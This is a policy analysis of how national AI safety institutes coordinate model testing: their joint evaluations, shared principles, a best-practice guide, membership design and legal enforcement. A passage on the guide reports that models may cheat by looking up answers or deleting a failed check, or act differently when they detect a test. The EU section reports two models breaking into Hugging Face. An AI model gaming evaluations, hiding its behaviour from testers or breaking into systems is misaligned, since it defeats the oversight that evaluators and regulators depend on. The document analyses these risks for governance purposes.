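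An institute without legal powers depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) learned in 2026 that this access can be fragile, because the US government had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. The US has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A medicines regulator does not depend on companies' goodwill in this way because it can refuse approval.

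The American institute was called the US AI Safety Institute at the launch, but by June 2025 it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The commerce secretary told CAISI to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests".

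National interest also played a part in ICH's founding, and it need not prevent agreement on how to run a test. But it could make it harder to agree on which risks to test for, or on whether to invite a country such as China.

### Three joint tests

The first joint test showed why the institutes needed common methods. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way to score the answers. One consisted of school mathematics problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text could not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

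| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before corrections | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore and the United States gave the model the same eight worked examples for the mathematics problems, yet their scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. The three teams compared their code and records and traced the differences to the limits they had set on how much the model could write while reasoning and the ways their software extracted the final answer. Once they corrected for both, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell to 1.6 points.

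The reading scores differed because the teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the model. The Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. Neither approach is wrong, since the American score is closer to the best the model can do and the others are closer to what an ordinary user might get. The institutes suggested reporting the range of results across different approaches.

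ICH's founders had to agree on which studies to require. The AI institutes ran the same test on the same model and got different scores, so they would have to agree on many small procedural details before one could safely rely on another's results.

The first test was also an easy case. Anyone could download the model, and the institutes acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal differences between good models. Experts from the three teams met every week and could inspect each other's work, which would be harder with an unreleased model that only one team had permission to test.

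Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise in February 2025. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone could download, in ten languages, and produced 6,000 newly translated prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated scores looked fairly similar across languages. But people who knew the languages read the answers and found errors in the automated grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. These reviewers sometimes disagreed about how to grade an answer, and asked for more detailed scoring rules. This time the institutes had agreed on their instructions for the cybersecurity tests in advance, which saved time afterwards.

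The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan actions and use tools to carry them out. Its full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), lists nine participants. The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, is not among them. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The UK led the cybersecurity tests.

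Two other language models graded the agents' behavior. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the automated graders were more lenient than the human reviewers because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. The participants concluded that such graders could not yet reliably replace people in judging agents.

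The agents also did poorly on safety. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversations. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In the cybersecurity tests, some agents ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have made the agents look less capable than they were. An institute that looked only at the final score would not have noticed the bugs.

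The participants did not mean to rank models, and the report does not name them. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds that Australia drew on experts from universities, a government research agency and private firms, so even a government institute may need outside help to run such tests.

### The principles of February 2026

CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Members discussed good testing practice with people from industry and technical organizations. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

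1. decide what a test is for before they design or run it;
2. explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
3. choose settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
4. check the quality of their results, even when money is short;
5. describe each test separately;
6. make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
7. report uncertainty and design tests that reflect real conditions;
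8. consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to these rules, which are as general as the device forum's principles on machine learning. But several address problems the institutes had encountered in their own tests. The second and third would have helped explain the conflicting scores of 2024, and the last follows from the multilingual exercise.

The members also listed five questions on which they had not agreed:

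- whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm;
- what evaluators should do first when they lack time and money;
- which results and methods they should keep secret;
- how flexible a standard report form should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with its search tools and filters, as well as the model inside it.

It is useful for a forum to publish its disagreements, which ICH seldom does.

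### The best-practice document of July 2026

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, beside another large research conference, with industry leaders and civil society organizations. At the same time, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first best-practice document. *Best Practice* is a 20-page guide to automated evaluation of language models, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It is meant for third-party evaluators, organizations that test an AI system but neither develop nor use it. The members expect businesses and governments to need such evaluators when deciding whether to adopt AI.

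The guide follows the order in which an evaluator would work.

The evaluator states why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.

When choosing existing benchmarks, the evaluator checks whether each one measures what its makers claim, whether it is too easy or too hard, and whether the answers may have been in the model's training data. If software will grade the answers, people should also grade a sample to check whether the software is reliable.

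The procedure should score every model the same way, but the instructions may differ, because wording that suits one model can make another look worse than it is.

To find out what a model can do, evaluators adjust its instructions and settings, recording every change, until it performs at the level they want to measure. They call this capability elicitation. They should make these adjustments on different questions from the ones they use for the final score.

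The evaluator starts the test with small trial runs, labels each version of the code, and keeps complete logs of what the model and the grader wrote.

A model may cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or deleting a check it has failed. It may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Evaluators should read transcripts to catch these errors and report any they find.

The guide contains few numbers, and the main ones are for dividing up a benchmark's questions. As a starting point, it recommends using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for adjusting the evaluation approach, and 20–30% for the final score. A footnote calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that a very large benchmark could set aside a smaller share for adjustments.

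On a small benchmark, this division could leave too few questions for a precise result. Canada's institute gives an example in a companion article, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry, ISED. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of scores one could expect on similar questions) runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87% might be no better. If the evaluator keeps only 30 of the 100 questions for the final test and the model gets 25 right, the score is still 83%, but a similar calculation gives a range of 66% to 93%. The evaluator has avoided tuning the model to the final questions, but the result can distinguish only between very different models. The guide advises evaluators to calculate how many questions they need, which should reveal the problem before they start.

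### How much the guide owes to the American draft

The AI Network's guide builds on a NIST draft on the same subject, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). The draft describes its practices as voluntary, and NIST invited public comments on it until 31 March 2026. The guide takes its principles for designing a procedure from the draft and refers to it about ten times, usually for more detail. The guide also adds advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on capability elicitation.

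Much of the other material comes from the UK and Singapore. The guide refers readers to British articles on elicitation and a Singaporean manual for testing applications, and recommends software from both countries. The two countries also ran the first joint test with the United States. The device forum's machine learning principles also began with three regulators. A small, experienced group can write a text quickly, and the guide appeared less than eight months after the San Diego meeting.

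Other members contributed too. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) mentions Australia's part in the work. But a country that has tested few models may find it hard to challenge a method proposed by the three countries that have tested the most.

The guide's bibliography lists the draft that NIST released for comment. If NIST changes its advice in the final version, evaluators who follow the guide's references could be using an outdated text until the members revise the guide.

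It is also unclear how much outsiders influenced the guide. Companies and technical organizations joined the discussions in San Diego. NIST consulted the public on its own draft, but the announcements of the AI Network's guide mention no public comment period. An evaluator who disagreed with its advice on dividing up questions, for instance, had no obvious way to object before publication.

### What the guide leaves out

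The guide covers only tests that already exist, and mostly tests of what a model is able to do. It excludes:

- building new tests;
- interpreting the results;
- agents;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses in its safeguards;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search;
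- specialist assessments of whether a model can do professional work;
- open-world evaluations, a newer kind of test that the members call an "emerging field".

The members started with a narrow scope because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and because other organizations had already published advice on agents and uplift studies. Much of the guide also applies to agents, though the members warn that agents raise extra problems, such as how to build a safe simulated environment.

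Still, the omissions include many of the tests that matter most for safety. Suppose a model scores 60% on questions about dangerous viruses. A government would need an uplift study to find out whether the model helps an untrained person make such a virus, and red-teaming to find out whether its safeguards would prevent that. It would also have to interpret the score to decide whether 60% is high enough to worry about. The mission statement named interpreting tests as an area for shared work, but the first guide does not cover it.

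Individual members have started to address some of the gaps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces three articles that address the open questions from February. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France advised evaluators with little money to first identify the decision their results will inform, then run light tests before expensive ones. Canada recommended openness by default, but would withhold dangerous material, successful attack methods, and enough test questions to keep developers from training models on the test. The EU AI Office also contributed an article to the series. The other members have not agreed to these individual institutes' views.

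### What has happened since July 2026

The members plan to write more best practices, especially about agents. The third joint test is a good starting point, as it already produced advice on matters such as how long to let an agent keep trying. UK AISI gives no date for the next document.

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went beyond voluntary guidance, calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The following month, Britain and Canada renewed a separate agreement between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists regular exchanges on testing methods, work on compatible security standards, and possible joint tests and staff exchanges. Two institutes that trust each other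 may be able to share sensitive results they would not give to all ten members.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) recognizes that the AI Network can help make test methods and results "more comparable and accessible". The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. This would give the AI Network's methods a practical use, because results in the same format are still hard to compare if evaluators ran the tests differently. But only four of the network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) signed, and the declaration is a diplomatic statement with no penalties.

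The United States did not sign, and its institute's future role is uncertain. The institute has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) adds that the institute has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. If the American institute keeps its work private, the other members will have to write their guidance on agents without a public American draft.

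## Whether the rules on industry and membership would suit AI institutes

AI institutes could copy ICH in letting companies help write technical guidance while public bodies make the decisions. They would have to give developers less power than drug companies have in ICH, because most institutes cannot keep a product off the market. ICH's practice of admitting regulators based on their record would also suit the AI Network, though it would judge applicants on different tasks.

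| Feature | Would it transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies help draft, governments decide (ICH) | With changes | Developers know things that institutes need to know, but they also control access to models |
| Companies as equal partners (GHTF) | No | Most institutes have no legal power at home to balance the developers' influence |
| Companies consulted on drafts (IMDRF) | Yes | It takes only a published draft and a comment period |
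| Admission by record of work (ICH) | With changes | Applicants have few agreed practices to apply so far |
| Observers first, members later (ICH) | With changes | Some material is too sensitive for observers |
| Permanent seats for founders (ICH) | No | An institute can lose its staff and budget quickly |

### How AI developers differ from drug companies

ICH's industry members are associations that each represent many companies, but the most advanced AI models come from a handful of developers. In September 2026 the White House drew up a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An expert sent by one of these companies to a working group on testing would be helping to write the test for their employer's next model.

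The expert's advice might also depend on the subject. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of a set of questions on dangerous viruses when testers use basic instructions, and 65% when they work to get its best performance. Its developer would rather publish the lower figure. On a mathematics test, the same developer would want testers to make every effort, because a high score helps to sell the model. Companies therefore have money at stake in how hard testers should try, even though it looks like a technical detail.

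AI developers hold much of the evidence, as drug companies do. But a medicines regulator can compare the files that every company has to submit, while most AI institutes see unreleased models and internal records only if a developer chooses to share them. Institutes and university researchers can, however, test released models themselves, whereas few outsiders can afford to run a trial of a new drug. The AI Network's members had run automated tests before they wrote a guide to them, so they needed developers' help less than they would for guidance on, say, testing a model securely before its release.

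Developers can influence an institute even without a vote, because they control its access to their models. An institute that annoyed a company with a strict draft might receive the company's next model late, or with little time for testing, and officials could anticipate this even if nobody made a threat.

Drug companies broadly agreed that they wanted to run each test once, but AI companies disagree about whether they want common oversight. Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the White House drafted an order for a public-private oversight body, and that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sought a framework with the government. One representative could hardly speak for both camps. The disagreement could still help officials, because a rival with its own technical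 staff is well placed to notice when a company's argument is mainly self-serving.

### The three designs applied to AI

The best argument for making developers equal partners, as device makers were in the GHTF, is that most institutes cannot compel anyone to follow their guidance, and a developer would find it harder to ignore a text it had agreed to. But companies can make commitments without having a vote on how institutes test. For example, six of them signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. Also, a device regulator that accepted a weak compromise in the GHTF could still refuse a dangerous device at home, but most AI institutes would have no power to refuse a dangerous model.

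American domestic policy has moved toward partnership with AI companies. President Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). If that board takes up testing methods, the American institute may come to the AI Network's meetings with positions that developers have already helped settle.

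ICH's design is more promising, but institutes should not let developers block a draft or lead the writing, as industry can in ICH. Developers' experts could still join drafting groups, supply evidence and record their objections. The institutes could then publish the objections with their own replies, so that outsiders could see how much influence the companies had.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a more restrictive role for companies shortly before the AI Network's first meeting. Companies would be observers with no part in decisions, and would join only the working groups that most needed their expertise, such as those on evaluation methods or model documentation. A group that set the AI Network's priorities would not necessarily include them. The institutes could limit companies to some meetings or to formal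 consultation, and could admit only those that had honored earlier voluntary safety commitments.

That last condition would reward companies for keeping their promises. But it would exclude developers that broke their promises or never made any, and the institutes might then know least about the models that worried them most. Officials would also have to decide whether companies had kept vaguely worded commitments. It would be simpler to admit any developer that supplies useful evidence and discloses its interests.

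The IMDRF's approach, consultation, is closest to what the AI Network already does, since companies attended its meetings in San Diego and Seoul, but the Network does not publish drafts for comment. A consultation as long as the IMDRF's might have delayed the July 2026 guide until the autumn, but evaluators who had not been at the meetings could have pointed out problems, such as how poorly the advice on dividing up questions suits a small benchmark. The institutes should probably consult on every document, and invite developers to help draft only when they cannot get the evidence another way.

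### Whether the Frontier Model Forum could represent developers

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose aims include safety and common standards for the most advanced models. It could do part of a trade association's job by collecting its members' comments and nominating experts. It would be a poor choice for the only industry seat, because a company that builds products on someone else's model may want more disclosure than the model's developer does, and developers who release models for anyone to download have other concerns. Makers of generic medicines were in a similar position in early ICH.

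Three of the four founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch a second organization, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American brokerage firms. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. FINRA answers to a federal agency, but the companies plan to go ahead "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

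SAFA would be more a rival source of guidance than a trade association. An evaluator that needed SAFA's certificate would probably follow SAFA's testing method, even if the AI Network recommended another. Li reports that the planners have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the American institute. Some of them think the institute lacks the resources for the testing that advanced models need. Critics fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who might have to meet standards they had no part in setting. Meta and many open-model developers would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations.

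The AI institutes could let SAFA comment on their drafts like anyone else, and ask it to adopt their guides instead of writing its own. They should not treat SAFA's approval as the industry's approval. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organization, which may not solve the problem.

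The United States already has a much broader group. NIST's consortium brought together more than 280 organizations, including nonprofits, state and local governments and large technology companies, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Any organization that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply. But NIST lists promoting American AI among the consortium's purposes, so the consortium could not represent companies elsewhere. Each member of the AI Network could instead consult a similar national group and share the results during drafting.

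### Seats for evaluators, academics and civil society

Third-party evaluators will have to use the guidance and may have seen how several companies' models behave, but they may also depend on those companies for income or access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. No developer should own or govern them. They should do no other significant business with developers, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and keep full control of what they publish. The letter also calls for companies to admit several evaluation organizations and let them report where their conclusions differ.

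The AI Network could use the conditions on ownership and payment to decide who may join a drafting group as an evaluator. These conditions would not remove every conflict of interest, because evaluators also gain when guidance calls for more testing. Academics could check the work of both evaluators and developers, particularly on statistics and on whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. Some academics will have built the benchmarks under discussion and should disclose that.

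The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) argues that civil society groups should have a place in the AI Network to hold it accountable and represent the public, but does not specify what that place would be. These groups would have more influence than patients' organizations had in early ICH if they took part in choosing topics. Choosing between guidance on fraud against the elderly and guidance on biological weapons depends partly on values, on which a developer's engineers have no special authority. Small charities would probably need money for travel and staff time to take part.

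### Proposals for tiers of membership

The AI Network has no published rules for admitting members. Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers:

| Tier | Who could join | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is new | Join working groups, use some resources and follow decisions without a vote |
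| Observer | Other countries, international organizations, universities and companies | Join particular projects and use some resources |

The aim was to let more countries take part without slowing down the institutes that could work on difficult technical problems. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating places for other core members.

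CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a Microsoft-funded report from a Washington think tank, tied influence more directly to contributions, giving a greater say to members that invested more time, money and expertise. CSIS expected this to favor the United States and Britain. New members would have to show they had the expertise and capacity to contribute. Other countries could take part through partnerships with groups such as the OECD and the G20. CSIS favored a wider membership in principle but warned that it could slow the group down and make agreement harder.

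In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compared groups of countries instead of tiers. A group of American allies could work quickly and had the most expertise, but other countries might not accept its standards. A group that included China would have more legitimacy, if the United States and China could agree to work together. Working through ISO and its partner body, the IEC, would bring in countries such as India and Brazil, but those bodies are slow and their delegates mostly lack deep knowledge of AI. Fort thought all three could operate side by side. The allies might agree on safety thresholds, the group with China on incident response plans, and the widest group on vocabulary.

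Adan and colleagues would judge a country mainly by whether it has an institute. This is easy to check, but a government could qualify by opening a small office. They acknowledged that it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to qualify for membership, and mentioned regional institutes as an alternative. Their rule might also have demoted the founding members Kenya and Australia, because CSIS noted in 2024 that neither had yet said whether it would set up an institute.

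Regional institutes would also complicate voting. *Safer together* cites the European Union's membership as a model for countries that cannot afford a separate institute. The AI Network includes both the EU and France, so if it began holding votes, members would have to decide whether a country could be represented both on its own and through the EU.

Events since 2024 have weakened the case for permanent seats. CSIS and Adan et al. both expected the American institute to lead, yet by late 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. ICH could safely give the FDA a permanent seat because the FDA's importance rests on American law and the size of the American market. The more established AI institutes had only about 20 to 30 staff each in 2024, and a new government can change an institute's budget and purpose within months. Members would do better to elect leaders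 for fixed terms.

A network also needs a secretariat to arrange meetings and keep records, and *Safer together* compares three ways to run one. Rotating the role among members shares influence but loses experience at each handover. A permanent office in one country is steadier, though other members may suspect it of bias. Hosting the secretariat at the United Nations or the OECD could provide legitimacy and regular funding, but would probably make decisions slower. Britain's role as coordinator is closest to the single-country arrangement.

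### What an admission test could require

None of these proposals would judge an applicant mainly by work it had already done with the other institutes, which is the great strength of ICH's test. By analogy, the AI Network could ask an institute to have:

- taken part in at least two joint tests;
- published its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them;
- applied the July 2026 guide in an evaluation of its own, and explained any departures from it.

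Joint tests would reveal more about an applicant than its attendance at meetings would. An applicant could repeat the first joint test and compare its scores with those of the three institutes that ran it. The scores should not have to match, because evaluators can reasonably give a model different instructions, but the applicant should be able to explain any difference.

Small countries could meet such a requirement. The second joint test depended on people who could judge answers in ten languages, and an institute with few engineers could still recruit them. A minimum budget or staff size would exclude some of these countries for no good reason.

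Applicants would need an invitation to a joint test before they could build a record, just as a regulator needs access to ICH's working groups. Members would also have to run joint tests regularly. The third joint test came out in July 2025, and a country that wanted to join after that would have had to wait for the next one to take part.

The condition about applying agreed practices is weaker for now, because the AI Network has issued only one guide and its members have no duty to use it. The United States was also absent from the third joint test. Existing members should have to show that they meet the same conditions as applicants, perhaps every three years, because demanding more from an applicant than from a founder would look unfair. ICH never made its founders meet its admission conditions, and newer members have reason to resent that.

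### Whether China and India could be observers

Adan and colleagues suggested two ways to include China. The Chinese government could become an associate, which would let members work with it on some subjects but not others. Britain did something similar at its 2023 AI Safety Summit by inviting Chinese officials to some of the meetings. Alternatively, the AI Network could admit particular Chinese institutions as observers. Candidates included the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed a widely used platform for evaluating models, and CAICT, a think tank within China's industry ministry that runs its own evaluations.

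Fort pointed out that China could be reluctant to join a forum made up mainly of countries closer to the United States, and a junior tier would hardly make the offer more attractive. Fort suggested that the American institute and a Chinese counterpart could talk directly instead. The politics have become harder since then. The American institute says it takes part in the AI Network partly to counter authoritarian influence, and a July 2026 briefing was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026).

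Security is also a good reason to keep some work private. Details of how a model is built, or of how testers got the best performance from it, could help a rival build a stronger one. Test results on cyberattacks may bear on national security. A company might also refuse to let one institute test a model if it knew many others would see the results. Adan and colleagues therefore recommended leaving access to unreleased models to agreements between companies and individual governments. They thought such material might be too sensitive even for some core members.

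They considered evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents much safer to share. Most of the AI Network's published work is of this kind. Its guide is public, and its first two joint tests used models that anyone could download. An observer from Beijing who helped draft a similar guide would learn little beyond what would be published a few months later. Private remarks about what the institutes cannot yet detect would reveal more, so members would need to keep those for closed sessions, much as the IMDRF opens only some of its sessions to affiliates.

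India would be an easier case. NIST (2026) named India's AI Impact Summit among the places where the members' discussions would continue, so some contact already exists. India could also supply people to check answers in Telugu, which the automated graders handled poorly in the second joint test. But India's ten years as an observer at ICH suggest that observer status alone may achieve little. The AI Network should let observers join tests of public models and count that work toward membership.

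The AI Network also has reason to admit new members sooner than ICH did, because ICH's later members inherited dozens of guidelines they had never voted on. The Network has issued only one guide, so newcomers can still help shape most of its methods.

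## Whether the adoption mechanism would work for AI guidance

Companies follow ICH's guidelines in large part because medicines regulators can refuse to approve their products. Most AI institutes have no such power over AI models. Guidance from the AI Network could still gain some force through the EU's AI Act and through American state laws that hold developers to their own published promises. In Britain, it would depend almost entirely on developers' goodwill and on what government departments require when they buy AI.

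*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how an institute can discover a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for more tests. The company can also mention government testing in its own report without disclosing what the testers found. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, but has not settled who could act on its findings.

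### What the EU can do to a model

The European Commission comes closest to having a medicines regulator's power. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao Ya, 2026, Yicai). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

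The important difference is that a new model stays on the market unless the Commission acts, while a new medicine needs EMA to act before it can be sold. The Commission has to build its case while people are using the model, and it cannot retrieve an open model that they have already downloaded. It also has to find out that something went wrong. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

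### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models one way to show that they comply with the Act. It is voluntary, and they may use other methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also reproduces the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models. Appendix 3 of that chapter sets three tests for evaluations:

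- internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate within the test and free of errors in method;
- external validity, meaning that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test;
- reproducibility, meaning that other people who use the same data, code and conditions get consistent results.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed all three when no standards for such evaluations existed. The Code does not name the AI Network's guide, which came out a year later, but the guide cites Appendix 3. The Code also allows the use of shared texts. Its signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover the same topics, and they can use technical evaluation standards to help show that a result is reproducible.

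But following the guide would not prove compliance. Appendix 3 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The Code defines "best practice" as whatever the developers of the most advanced models accept as best, so ten governments cannot create one just by calling a document best practice. The guide's subject is also a poor fit. The Code mentions automated evaluations as an example of the lighter tests that developers run during a model's life, and those need not meet Appendix 3. The full assessment before release may call for tests of agents or human uplift studies, which the guide leaves out. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help evaluations meet the same three tests, including suggestions for uplift studies, so the members could start from it.

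The AI Office would check compliance, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. They expected the strictest duties to fall on 5 to 15 developers, which would mean about two to seven of the 36 staff for each developer. They also warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

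### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In New York and Illinois, whose laws closely follow California's, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The AI Network's guide could be one of these, but the developer chooses which to use. A developer could probably meet the requirement by explaining that it had considered the guide and preferred its own methods.

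Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a developer commits in its framework to following the guide, the state attorney general can enforce that promise even though no legislature has voted on the guide. This resembles ICH's Step 5, except that the developer, rather than a regulator, implements the guide.

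It also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. The penalties are small too. For a developer just above the laws' $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. A developer can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

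Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether a company met its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass.

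Officials have some ways to name a text themselves. New York's new office for the law can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both states can also recognize federal guidance, but only on reporting safety incidents, which would not help a guide to testing. Another Illinois bill, as introduced, would have treated developers as complying with one of its requirements if they agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice. That would have given a European text legal effect in an American state without a treaty.

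Federal policy could remove all of these hooks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome and called for federal law to override them.

### Government purchasing and voluntary adoption

A government can refuse to buy a model even where it has no power to ban it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that UK AISI help set requirements for evaluators that test AI for public bodies, especially in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that meet them. A contract could require an evaluation that follows the AI Network's guide, and officials could turn down a product that had not been evaluated that way.

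This is still only a proposal, and it would cover only what the government buys, so a developer could decline the contract and keep selling to everyone else. But it would suit Britain, because a department can usually add such a term to a contract without new legislation. The guide would also be suitable, because the members wrote it for evaluators of this kind.

Software could also spread agreed practices. Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software, already has users in several other national institutes and among independent evaluators. If UK AISI built an agreed practice into Inspect's default settings, many evaluators would follow it without reading the guide, because most people keep default settings unless they have a reason to change them.

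Developers can also adopt shared methods in their frameworks without a law requiring it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, hosts a framework that repeats the Code's three tests of validity and marks which passages derive from the Code (METR, 2025). Text from a voluntary code can therefore spread into company documents fairly quickly. But a company can easily copy a phrase, and where no law applies, nobody outside the company has to check what the company does.

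| Hook | Does it name a shared evaluation text? | How the AI Network's text could enter | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it allows reliance on international standards | Advice from the AI Office, or a revised Code | The AI Office |
| California's law | No | A developer promises to follow it | The attorney general |
| New York's law | No | A developer's promise, or a state rule | A state office and the attorney general |
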